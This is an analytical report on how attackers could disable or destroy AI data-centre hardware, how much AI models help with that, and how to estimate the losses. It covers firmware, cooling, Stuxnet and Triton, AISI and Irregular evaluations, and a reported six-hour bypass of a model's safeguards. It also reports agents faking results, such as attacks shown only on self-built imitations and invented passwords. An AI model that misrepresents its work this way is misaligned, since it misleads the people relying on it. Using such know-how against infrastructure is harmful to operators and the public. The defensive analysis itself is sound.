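Staff can run pumps, chillers and breakers by hand when they can't trust the control system. The Sydney accident showed that this requires enough people on site who have practised it. Manual operation can restore cooling after a shutdown, but it is too slow to save a chip that overheats within seconds.

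Separate networks make it harder for an intruder to move from office computers or servers to the cooling and power equipment. If the cluster software must exchange messages with the building management system, NVIDIA recommends a firewall and encryption. The operator can also restrict which commands pass between the two systems. The controllers for spare pumps and second power feeds should not share passwords or remote access with the main ones, because one intrusion could then disable both.

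An operator can guard against sudden changes in load by limiting how quickly a large group of GPUs raises or lowers its power use, and utilities can make such a limit a condition of connection. Ji and colleagues note that ordinary AI training also causes large swings, so Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have jointly proposed software controls, energy storage in the racks and smoother power use by the GPUs. For the faster variation in Bit2Watt, they recommend batteries, supercapacitors and filters. They also recommend watching for GPUs that change their load in unison, but the operator would need faster sensors for this, because a typical rack power meter takes only one reading a second.

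## What an attacker has to know about operating systems, firmware and equipment

An intruder in a data centre's networks still has to know how to do damage there. This can require knowledge of the operating system and the software that runs on it, the firmware beneath them, the behaviour of the physical equipment, and the configuration of the particular site. An outsider can learn some of these much more easily than others.

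| Knowledge | Example | Where an attacker can get it | Useful elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system and its software | How Linux manages disks and accounts | Mostly public; the owner's private software exists only at the target | Almost everywhere |
| Firmware | How a BMC checks an update | Partly public; the rest by studying the same model of board | Wherever the same model is in use |
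| Behaviour of equipment | How much excess voltage a chip survives | Principles are public; exact limits come from tests on a copy, or from the manufacturer | On the same model or design |
| Site configuration | Which network leads to the pumps, and what would stop them | Mostly at the target, or from its suppliers and contractors | Very little |

Most AI servers run Linux, whose source code anyone can read. An attacker can use an ordinary computer to practise wiping disks or gaining administrator rights. The main exception is private software, such as the programs a large AI company writes to divide work among its GPUs. An outsider would have to steal a copy to study it. But an attacker can erase a disk without understanding the programs stored on it.

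Firmware is less open. Manufacturers publish manuals and updates for many boards, and an attacker can buy a board to study, but important documents may be confidential. Chen and Oswald could not set a precise voltage on the ASRock board for lack of documentation.

Textbooks cover the physics of overheating and excess voltage but don't give the limits of a particular product. A manufacturer may publish a chip's safe voltage range, but not how far outside that range the chip fails within seconds, or whether a protective circuit acts first. To find out, an attacker would have to ruin some chips or steal the manufacturer's test results.

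### Knowledge of a particular site

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017), in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, examined how an attacker would learn about an industrial plant. They built a small test system of tanks, pumps and valves with ordinary industrial controllers, and worked out what an attacker would need to know to overfill a tank without the staff noticing.

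A controller identifies each valve, pump or sensor by an address, and its program may not record what the address stands for. The copy of the program on an engineer's laptop had notes explaining which address belonged to which valve. A copy taken from the controller could lack these notes, so the attacker would have to find the missing information in operators' screens, stored data and drawings. No single source contained all of it. Green and colleagues found that matching addresses to equipment was among the slowest parts of the work.

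The attacker also had to hide the damage. In one attack, the tank overfilled while the main display showed a normal level. The attack did not affect a remote monitoring unit's own sensor, so an independent sensor can be a useful defence.

Green and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to gather this knowledge again for each plant. Even two water treatment works differ in size, equipment and settings. A simpler attack may work at many sites if their owner uses the same device at all of them.

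Green and colleagues' test system was much simpler than a real plant, so it probably understates the work an attack would take. The more important objection is that a saboteur may not need to hide. Green and colleagues accept that an attacker without detailed knowledge could still cause "obvious, noticeable, immediately detectable disruption", which might be enough for someone who wants to stop an AI project.

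Some knowledge of a plant is not on any computer. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Rebecca Slayton's paper in *International Security*, explains that engineers pass much of it to one another without writing it down. An attacker may need spies to get it, which is expensive and risky.

AI data centres may be easier to learn about than most factories. NVIDIA publishes reference designs for its racks, and a company may build many halls to the same plan, so a contractor who has worked in one could know a lot about the others. But a published design does not include passwords or alarm limits, or show which interlocks the staff have bypassed. Even small gaps can matter. At the Polish heat plant, a missing port number probably prevented damage to the motor drives.

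### Does every version need its own exploit?

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Engineers who doubt that anyone could destroy the world's GPUs argue that an attacker would need hundreds of exploits ready at the same time, because operating systems come in so many versions.

An attacker may need to know which version of a program the target runs, because an exploit often depends on how the program arranges its data in memory, and this can change between versions. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 used a flaw that existed in many versions of Windows, but it spread mainly among computers with Windows 7. Computers with Windows XP tended to crash instead of becoming infected. Firmware varies even more, because each manufacturer adapts it to its own boards.

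Different versions of an operating system share a lot of code. Dirty COW, a flaw that let an ordinary Linux user gain administrator rights, was in Linux from 2007 to 2016, so it affected most editions released in that time.

Ablon and Bogart's RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) suggests that such long lives are common. It examined more than 200 exploits for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them. The vulnerabilities remained publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years. After finding a vulnerability, exploit developers took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit.

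The 22-day figure is a poor estimate of how long an attack on hardware would take. It excludes the time needed to find the vulnerability and learn about the target. The exploits also came from a single skilled group and were mostly for widely used software, so the study provides little evidence about server firmware or cooling controllers. It also predates AI systems that can help write exploits.

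Many attacks don't need an exploit for each software version. The attacker who hit Viasat sent valid management commands, and the attacker in Poland used factory passwords. An administrator's password gives much the same power on an old version of Linux as on a new one.

How the target's own machines are divided among versions therefore matters more than how many versions exist in the world. Suppose a cluster runs four versions, on 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of its servers. An attacker with an exploit for the most common version can reach 60% of the servers, and a second exploit, for the next most common version, raises that to 85%. Reaching every server would take four exploits, but losing 60% would stop a training run that needs most of the cluster. Operators often try to keep a whole cluster on one version, because differences between servers make faults harder to trace.

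### Variety and shared parts

The same balance between variety and shared parts exists throughout an AI data centre:

| Part | What varies | What many targets share |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Versions, settings and private software | Linux |
| BIOS and BMC firmware | Each server maker's changes | Code from a few suppliers, such as AMI |
| Accelerators | Makers and generations | NVIDIA's drivers and firmware |
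| Power and cooling | Layout, capacity and settings | Controllers from a few large manufacturers |

Shared firmware can spread a flaw to competing companies, as AMI's MegaRAC did. In 2023 the security company Binarly reported LogoFAIL, a group of flaws in the code that displays a manufacturer's logo when a computer starts. All three main independent BIOS suppliers had such flaws, so hundreds of models were vulnerable. As with MegaRAC, customers could get the fixes only through their computer's maker.

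An attacker might use one flaw to enter BMCs from several makers but need different firmware to disable each board. Chen and Oswald's results varied even among boards from one maker, Supermicro.

Accelerators vary, and Google's TPUs are the clearest example. An attack designed for NVIDIA's boards would probably not work on them. Google designs the chips and runs most of them in its own data centres, so an outsider can rent a TPU but would struggle to buy one and take it apart.

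Google still depends on large numbers of similar machines. If an attacker learned, perhaps from an employee, how to disable one TPU server, the same method might work on many others. Custom chips therefore protect the world's supply of accelerators better than they protect the company that makes them.

Variety also burdens defenders, because an operator who buys servers from several makers has more firmware to update and may neglect some of it. Mixing suppliers is most useful where one machine can take over another's work, as with spare cooling units. It helps much less if losing either machine would stop the cluster.

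### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges at Natanz required all four kinds of knowledge. Its creators had to break into Windows computers, alter industrial controllers, understand how centrifuges fail and know how Iran had arranged them. The worm damaged equipment only where it found the arrangement its creators expected. It infected about 100,000 computers around the world, but Natanz is the only plant known to have suffered physical damage.

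Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* describes an early version of Stuxnet that raised the pressure inside Iran's centrifuges and a later one that changed the speed of their rotors. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the worm on similar centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear site. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged the operation.

Even with this preparation, Stuxnet destroyed only part of the plant. Centrifuges broke at unusually high rates in late 2009 and 2010, according to Van Dine of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but estimates of the loss vary:

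| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cato Institute | Up to 10% of Iran's centrifuge capacity |
| Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* | About 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges, or 11% |
| Zetter (2014), *Countdown to Zero Day* | 1,000 to 2,000 of about 8,700 replaced within a few months, or 11 to 23% |

Zetter's range covers replaced centrifuges, including some that Iran would have replaced without an attack. Iran normally replaced up to 10% of its centrifuges each year.

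Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme differ even more. Slayton puts it at less than three months, while some US officials reportedly believed it was 18 months to two years. The officials had access to secret intelligence, but they had a reason to present the operation as a success.

The limited damage was partly deliberate. Langner argues that the attackers could have broken many more centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out slowly, so that Iran would blame poor equipment. The damage Stuxnet did is therefore not an upper limit for such an attack. An attacker willing to be discovered might have done more damage, but could probably have done so only once.

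### What Stuxnet cost

Scholars lean towards the view that cyberspace favours attackers but have not reached a consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that any such advantage shrinks when the target is physical infrastructure. She estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Stuxnet, while Iran's defence cost tens of millions.

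The attackers behind Stuxnet spent most of their money on intelligence and skilled people, and little on finding a way into the computers. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in *The Economics of Cyberwar* that Stuxnet used four zero-days, each of which might have sold for $100,000. At that price all four would have cost $400,000, or at most 0.2% of a $200 million operation.

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier because it was an enormous operation against an isolated target with rather cheap security. Its cost may therefore be a poor guide to other attacks. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, replies that researchers also study disasters such as Chernobyl for their importance, whether or not they are typical. She accepts that her figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

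Valeriano's objection is strong for AI hardware. An attacker who only wanted to brick servers would not need years of secret control over a nuclear plant, so the operation could be far cheaper. Slayton's estimate is more relevant to a hidden attack on cooling or power equipment, which would again require understanding one particular site.

A high cost would not necessarily stop a government. Slayton estimates that each side valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, far more than Stuxnet cost. A government might value a rival's leading AI project just as highly. The cost is a bigger obstacle for criminals and small groups.

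### Triton

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to alter the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. These controllers, Triconex models made by Schneider Electric, shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. FireEye, the security company that investigated, found that the attackers had first gained access to a computer that engineers used to program the controllers.

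The attackers had worked out how this product's programming software communicated with the controllers, and they used a previously unknown flaw in its firmware. Investigators told the New York Times that someone could buy the parts to practise on from eBay for about $40,000.

But each controller had several processors that checked one another's work. The attackers made a mistake that caused the altered code to fail one of these checks, and the controllers shut the plant down safely. The owner investigated the shutdown, and the investigators found the malware.

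Nobody has established publicly what the attackers planned to do next. They may have wanted to disable the safety system before causing an explosion or damaging equipment. FireEye found no second program that would have caused such damage. Triton therefore shows that attackers can reach a safety system, but not that these attackers knew how to destroy the plant.

The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. A data centre may have similar switches on its safety equipment, and its staff should check after maintenance that these are set to block changes.

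### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that hackers can rarely make an operation fast, intense and well controlled at the same time. Speed depends on the time between starting work and producing an effect. Intensity combines the severity of the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control includes both the attacker's hold over the target's systems and the ability to limit the effects.

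These goals conflict because hackers need time to study a system, and hurrying makes mistakes more likely. Reaching more machines also makes the attack more likely to be discovered. Maschmeyer notes that discovery usually means failure, because the victim can remove the malware and fix the flaw.

| Operation | Time to develop | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone | Poor; spread to organisations in 65 countries, including Russia |
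| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets; reversible damage | Better; did not spread automatically |
| Stuxnet | 5 years | Physical damage at one plant | Precise damage, but the worm spread far beyond it |

NotPetya and BadRabbit are especially useful to compare because they used largely the same code and Maschmeyer attributes both to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The group added measures to limit BadRabbit's spread. BadRabbit took twice as long to develop as NotPetya and did very little damage. Two operations cannot prove a general rule, though, and none of the five that Maschmeyer studied tested his prediction that greater speed reduces both intensity and control.

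In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) accepts the trade-off but thinks Maschmeyer underestimates attacks that reach many victims through shared software. Russian intelligence gained access to 18,000 organisations through network management software from SolarWinds, which they all used. Chinese hackers broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers and made little effort to stay hidden. Healey points out that the most successful attacks in Maschmeyer's research, NotPetya and the attack on Viasat, were also of this kind.

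In reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) argues that every such operation relies on secretly exploiting a system, so the trade-off always applies. It also argues that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Maschmeyer judges an operation by its political results. NotPetya reduced Ukraine's economic output by about 0.5% in 2017, but it did not change Ukraine's pro-European policy and led to sanctions against Russia. An attacker who only wanted computers to stop working might consider the same operation a success. A government would still have to worry that malware designed for NVIDIA servers could reach its own NVIDIA servers.

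Uniform equipment may also make the trade-off less severe. Maschmeyer expects simpler, more standardised industrial systems could make it easier to cause physical damage at scale, although attackers could still lose control. AI clusters are already unusually uniform. But a project that takes five years, as Stuxnet did, could easily outlast the servers it was meant to destroy. NVIDIA now introduces a new generation of accelerators about once a year, so the attackers would have to keep learning new boards.

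### Why destruction is harder to rehearse than theft

A thief who wants to copy an AI model can practise on almost any Linux server. If the first attempt copies only half the files, the thief may be able to return for the rest. The victim may not notice, because the originals are still there.

An attacker needs equipment that matches the target to test on. For bricking, this may cost little more than one server, since the attacker can usually reload the firmware and try again. Some tests can use a software imitation of the board. Testing physical destruction is more expensive because each successful test ruins a part, and an imitation cannot show for certain how much voltage a real chip will survive.

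A few successful tests are also weak evidence that a method would work across a whole fleet. A method that worked on only 22% of chips would succeed twice in a row, as Chen and Oswald's did, about one time in twenty (0.22² ≈ 0.05). To be 95% confident that a method works on at least 90% of chips, an attacker would need 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. At $40,000 per GPU, those tests would cost about $1.2 million. An attacker who knew why the chips fail might need fewer tests.

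A government could afford this, and one with its own AI data centres may already have the right GPUs. A whole rack, or a working copy of the target's cooling system, would be harder to obtain. A test on a few servers also would not show whether ten thousand would accept the same command before staff noticed and stopped the attack.

Attackers sometimes avoid the cost of separate tests by rehearsing on real victims. In May 2017, Sandworm infected 134 victims with malware called XData, sent through the Ukrainian software company it used a month later to spread NotPetya. A Ukrainian security expert told Maschmeyer that XData may have been a trial to map the victims' networks. Defenders could have taken it as a warning, but NotPetya still got through.

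Staff at the plant attacked with Triton also missed the warning from a failed attack. Safety controllers shut down part of the plant in June 2017, but the staff treated the shutdown as a mechanical or equipment fault. They discovered the intrusion only after another shutdown in August.

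## How much of that knowledge AI systems can supply

AI systems can already supply much of what an attacker needs to know about operating systems and ordinary networks, and the newest ones are good at working out what unfamiliar firmware does. There is far less evidence that they can supply the physical limits of a chip or the layout of a particular cooling plant. Most of the evidence comes from tests of AI agents, which are language models connected to software so that they can run commands, read the results and choose what to try next.

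### Flaws in operating systems

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes the model as "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic says it used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser.

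Finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned that the model could also turn flaws into working pieces of an attack and join them together. The developers in RAND's 2017 study took a median of 22 days to write an exploit, so a model that does this work well could save an attacker weeks.

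The figure of thousands comes from Anthropic. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and that Anthropic had not yet reported how many had been confirmed. It also describes one flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash machines running the OpenBSD operating system. A crash is step 1 on the repair scale, so even a serious operating system flaw does not necessarily let an attacker destroy anything.

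A separate test suggests that writing exploits is still hard for AI. *ExploitGym* examined whether agents could build working exploits for 898 real flaws, including some in the core of Linux. The best models succeeded on "a non-trivial fraction" of them, but the task remained largely difficult.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. One test for this level in the 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework was whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

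The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on real software and devices. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the systems keep their normal defences where possible, and nobody plants flaws in them or tells the model where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found a zero-day in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server.

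But Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. So although the outside test confirms a large improvement, it doesn't by itself show that Astra meets the 2025 definition of Critical. OpenAI may have other evidence that it does.

Administrator rights over Linux matter most as a starting point for attacks on AI hardware. They are enough to wipe disks. Chen and Oswald's attack on processors began with them, as did Eclypsium's attack on server firmware.

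### Taking over a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports better results a month later for a newer version of the same model. AISI also has a simulation called Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

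| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Did not finish |
| GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Did not finish |
| Newer Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and the difference between three and six successes could be partly luck. The average number of steps completed is more informative. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

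The simulation is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network instead of having to break in. The network has no active defenders and lacks the usual security tools, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Security software stopped the wiper at the larger Polish heat plant, so adding the missing defences to the simulation could make the model's attack fail.

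Irregular separately tested the models' ability to avoid detection. Astra succeeded in 52% of these tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, although Astra was better in every other category. This compares only two models on a small set of tasks, but it suggests that AI may be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in.

The Last Ones is also small. AISI puts it at about 20 machines in four sub-networks. A data centre has thousands of machines, but if they are nearly identical, an attacker who understands one needs little extra knowledge for the rest.

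Later models have done better still. GPT-5.6 Sol got the best result on The Last Ones in a comparison that included Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once. It succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who can use these models

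Companies add safeguards that block requests for help with attacks, so an attacker may not get everything a model could provide. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards.

Safeguards matter even less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. On The Last Ones, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. If open-weight models stay that close behind, small groups will have access to today's best network-attack skills within a year, however tightly the leading companies restrict their own models.

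The software used with a model also greatly affects its performance. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, 67 points behind Mythos. With software that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task, Sonnet 5 performed almost as well as Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. A specialist may have to write that software, but others can then copy it. An assessor who tests a model without such software could therefore underestimate what an attacker can do with it.

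### Understanding firmware

Manufacturers often distribute firmware without its source code, the readable version that programmers write. An attacker then has to reverse-engineer the firmware, working out what it does from the instructions the processor runs. Two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how well AI can do this.

For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 programs averaging nearly 17,000 lines and kept them private, so no model could have been trained on them. They made 262 versions of these programs, many with protections against analysis, and set six tasks for each version. A version counted as solved only if a model completed all six.

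| Model | Solved with safeguards | Solved without safeguards, per attempt | Solved without safeguards, at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first column leaves out runs that safeguards blocked or that failed for technical reasons. For Astra, this excluded 81 of the 262 versions. The runs without safeguards also had no spending limit and used different supporting software, so the table doesn't show the effect of safeguards alone. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the results without safeguards come from the companies' internal tests.

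Three of the programs were firmware for an invented secure chip, with encrypted start-up code and decoy functions. Without safeguards, four of the five models tested gained full control of the simulated chip on every attempt. This is the best evidence that AI can handle an unfamiliar device, but it covers only six versions of three fairly small programs, and Spence and colleagues gave the models a working simulation of the chip to experiment on.

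*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much less information, only the catalogue number of a publicly known flaw in a real device, usually a home router. The agent had to find the right firmware, unpack it, get it running on another computer and show that the flaw worked. Five models each tried 30 flaws three times. Only eight of the 150 combinations of model and flaw (5.3%) succeeded.

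The agents were good at collecting facts about a flaw, scoring 13.9 out of 15 on average in each model's best attempts. They scored only 3.7 out of 20 at getting the device's software to run. This software often depends on a particular processor, stored settings and other hardware that an ordinary computer lacks. Six of the 16 successful runs involved a router with the same type of processor as the test computer, which made this step much easier.

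In 45.3% of runs, the agent wrote its own imitation of the flaw and demonstrated the attack on that, without ever running the real firmware. The reports often looked convincing, and an attacker who believed such a report might target a device using a method that had never worked on it. For one Xiaomi flaw, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable. In the only run where it checked, it found the firmware on the manufacturer's download site.

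The two studies are compatible. He et al. did not test the newest models, and Astra might do much better. Their task was also harder because the agents had to build their own test environment, whereas Spence et al. supplied one. For the best models, understanding firmware may no longer be the main obstacle, but getting real firmware to run and confirming that an attack works could still be difficult.

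Confirming that an attack works is especially important because the best models still make mistakes. Astra tried each of the 262 versions four times and produced both correct and incorrect solutions for 69. Spence and colleagues used a private grading program to tell which solutions were correct. An attacker could check by testing on a matching board.

A simple calculation shows how much that board helps. Suppose an attack has five parts, each as hard as one of these versions, and the results are independent. If Astra tried each part once, it would get all five right about 53% of the time (0.88⁵). With four tries at each part and a way to recognise a correct one, it would get all five right 96% of the time (0.992⁵).

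Neither study tested the firmware of an AI server. By June 2026, Irregular's tests included phones and routers but not yet embedded systems, the category closest to a BMC. Much of a BMC's software may be easier for a model to understand than the invented chip's, because many BMCs run Linux. But understanding the firmware does not give an attacker the manufacturer's signing key.

### Controlling industrial equipment

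In early tests on the Cooling Tower simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 1.4 of the seven steps (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later failed too, but they got stuck on ordinary computers before reaching the industrial controls, so their failures are little evidence of how well they could attack such equipment. In May, the newer Mythos Preview got past those computers and finished the whole simulation in three of ten attempts.

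This shows that AI can carry out at least one attack on a simulated industrial system without human help. The same model might still fail to damage a real cooling plant, because a simulation contains only the behaviour its designers put into it. A real plant may have a hardwired interlock that does not appear in any computer file, or a valve that staff have learned to operate by hand.

In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026), the robotics security company Alias Robotics reports that its AI agent came sixth among more than 1,200 teams in an industrial security contest. This is more evidence that AI can learn the general methods of industrial hacking, although the company sells such agents and so has an interest in reporting good results. Contest puzzles have also been checked to make sure they can be solved, whereas an attacker can't assume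 that a real plant can be successfully attacked.

Real intrusions would be better evidence, but few public accounts are detailed enough to show what the AI contributed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for most of the hands-on work of breaking into companies and government agencies. The group was spying, and Anthropic described no damage to industrial equipment. Claude's output sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work, which would be a serious problem in an attack where the first error could alert the staff.

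### Is there still a shortage of specialists?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI largely removes the shortage of security specialists. They say expertise that once took years to acquire is now available at a cost "approaching zero". Spence and colleagues' results support part of this. With safeguards on, Astra cost about $13.50 for each program version it worked on, while a human expert could need days for the same work.

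The speed comparison in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues is less convincing. Their agent finished a set of contest puzzles 11 times faster than people did overall, but most of the advantage came from puzzles rated "very easy". The recorded human time for those puzzles totals nearly ten days, which probably includes time when nobody was working on them. On the two hardest levels, the agent was slower than people. The agent used older models than Astra, so these figures are weak evidence of what is possible now.

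The opposing position is that expertise alone cannot supply the remaining knowledge. An AI, like even the best human expert, also needs a site's documents and a board to test.

Both positions are partly right, and the kind of damage determines which matters more. To brick a fleet of servers, an attacker mainly needs to understand Linux, the management network and the firmware. AI can help with all of these, and a single matching server may be enough for testing. The knowledge needed for step 2 damage is already easy to obtain, and the knowledge for steps 3 and 4 is probably becoming easier to obtain.

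For physical destruction, by contrast, a model could suggest a voltage, but someone would still have to try it on real chips to find out whether it destroyed them. AI could reduce how many bad designs get tested, but not how many successful tests an attacker needs before trusting a method across a fleet.

Site knowledge lies between these cases. Green and colleagues found it slow to match a controller's addresses to real valves and pumps. Language models are good at combining drawings, screens and stored data, so an intruder who had stolen this material might use one to finish the matching in hours instead of weeks. But the intruder would still have to steal the material, and some of what engineers know isn't written down. None of the tests described here measured how much a model would help with this work.

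Several kinds of evidence could change this assessment:

| Evidence | Would suggest AI has removed the shortage | Would suggest other knowledge is still scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware tests | New models get a real device's firmware running from little more than a flaw's catalogue number | New models still attack imitations, or succeed only with a matching board |
| Industrial simulations | Models succeed against active defenders and poorly documented equipment | Success falls sharply when the equipment's labels or drawings are missing |
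| Real attacks | A group with no hardware specialists bricks servers or damages a plant | AI-assisted intruders reach the controls but cause only short outages |
| Attackers' preparations | Attacks follow soon after a new server goes on sale | Attackers still buy boards, recruit insiders and spend months in the network |

A successful attack by a small criminal group would be much stronger evidence that AI had supplied the necessary knowledge than one by a government, because governments already have specialists.

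### The same systems in defenders' hands

Defenders can use the same models, and they start with knowledge that an attacker has to steal. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside Mythos Preview so that organisations could find and fix flaws in important software before similar models became widely available. AISI tested its own live systems with several models. The models found and exploited critical flaws that nobody had noticed, and the best ones combined several flaws to reach data they should not have been able to see. AISI has since fixed the flaws.

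The models also produced many false or exaggerated warnings, especially when they worked from source code. AISI relied on engineers who knew its systems to decide which warnings were real. An operator with such engineers can check a model's claims quickly, but an outsider may have to test them on the live target and risk being discovered.

AI can also help defenders rehearse attacks. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States had Claude imitate known attacks on a model of an industrial plant so they could repeat an attack after each change to the defences. The researchers wrote some of the tools in advance, so the work still needed people who understood the plant.

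Detecting an intrusion as it happens is harder for current models. SecurityBrief reports on a test by the security company Simbian in which leading models fell well short of working as defenders on their own. Simbian has a commercial interest in the result, but it still gives operators a reason to keep human staff watching the network.

Defenders also have to install the fixes, and AI does not necessarily make that faster. As with the MegaRAC flaw, operators may have to wait for their server makers to release a fix. If AI finds many more flaws in BMC firmware, operators who take months to update will be exposed to more of them at once. A data centre that can test and install firmware across its fleet in days will benefit much more from AI's help.

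## How to estimate the loss across a data centre and the time to recover

The loss from an attack on a data centre depends on how many machines it disables and how long each one stays out of service. An assessor can combine the two by counting GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Count the servers that the attack could affect if nothing stopped it.
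2. Leave out those that run different software or that the attacker can't reach.
3. Sort the remaining servers by the repair they would need.
4. For each group, multiply the number of GPUs by the hours they would be out of service, then add the results.

### Counting the disabled servers

The estimate should count exposed servers by firmware version, because server makers put their own firmware on BMC chips and an attack on one version may fail on another. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's BMC chips, so counting by chip would suggest that most servers are exposed to the same attack.

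An imaginary site has 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each, or 100,000 GPUs in total. If the attack works on the firmware in 60% of the servers and the attacker can reach half of the management network, multiplying the two gives 30%, or 3,750 servers.

This multiplication is accurate only if the vulnerable firmware is spread evenly across the network. If the operator has already updated most of the half that the attacker can reach, as few as 10% of the site's servers could be both reachable and vulnerable. If almost all the old firmware is in that half, the share could be as large as 50%. An operator with a good inventory can instead count the servers that meet both conditions.

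### A worked example

Assume that all 3,750 servers need a technician to restore their firmware by hand (step 4 on the repair scale). The other inputs are assumptions too:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Disabled servers | 3,750, with 30,000 GPUs |
| Work on each server | 2 hours |
| Technicians | 40, each working 8 hours a day |
| Start of repairs | Immediately |

The repairs take 7,500 hours of work. Forty technicians work a total of 320 hours a day, so they finish in about 23 days. If they return servers to service at a steady pace from the first day to the last, the average server is out for a little under 12 days. The loss is about 8.4 million GPU-hours, or about 12% of the 72 million the whole site could supply in a 30-day month.

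If 5% of the disabled servers, about 188, cannot be repaired by hand and have to wait 26 weeks for new boards, they alone lose about 6.6 million GPU-hours. The other disabled servers lose about 7.6 million, slightly less than before because the technicians have fewer servers to repair, so the total is 14.2 million. The servers waiting for boards are only 1.5% of the site but account for almost half of the loss.

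Doubling one input at a time shows how much each affects the total:

| Change | GPU-hours lost |
|---|---|
| None | 14.2 million |
| Twice as many disabled servers | 43.6 million |
| Twice as much work on each server | 21.8 million |
| Twice as long a wait for boards | 20.8 million |
| Twice the share of servers that need boards | 19.9 million |
| Twice as many technicians | 10.4 million |

The number of disabled servers has the largest effect on the loss because, when repairs are manual, having more servers out of service also makes each one wait longer for a technician. The loss from manual repairs is 12gN²h/W, where N is the number of servers, g is the number of GPUs in each, h is the hours of work per server and W is the technician-hours available each day. Tripling the number of servers therefore multiplies this loss by nine, unless the operator can bring in more technicians.

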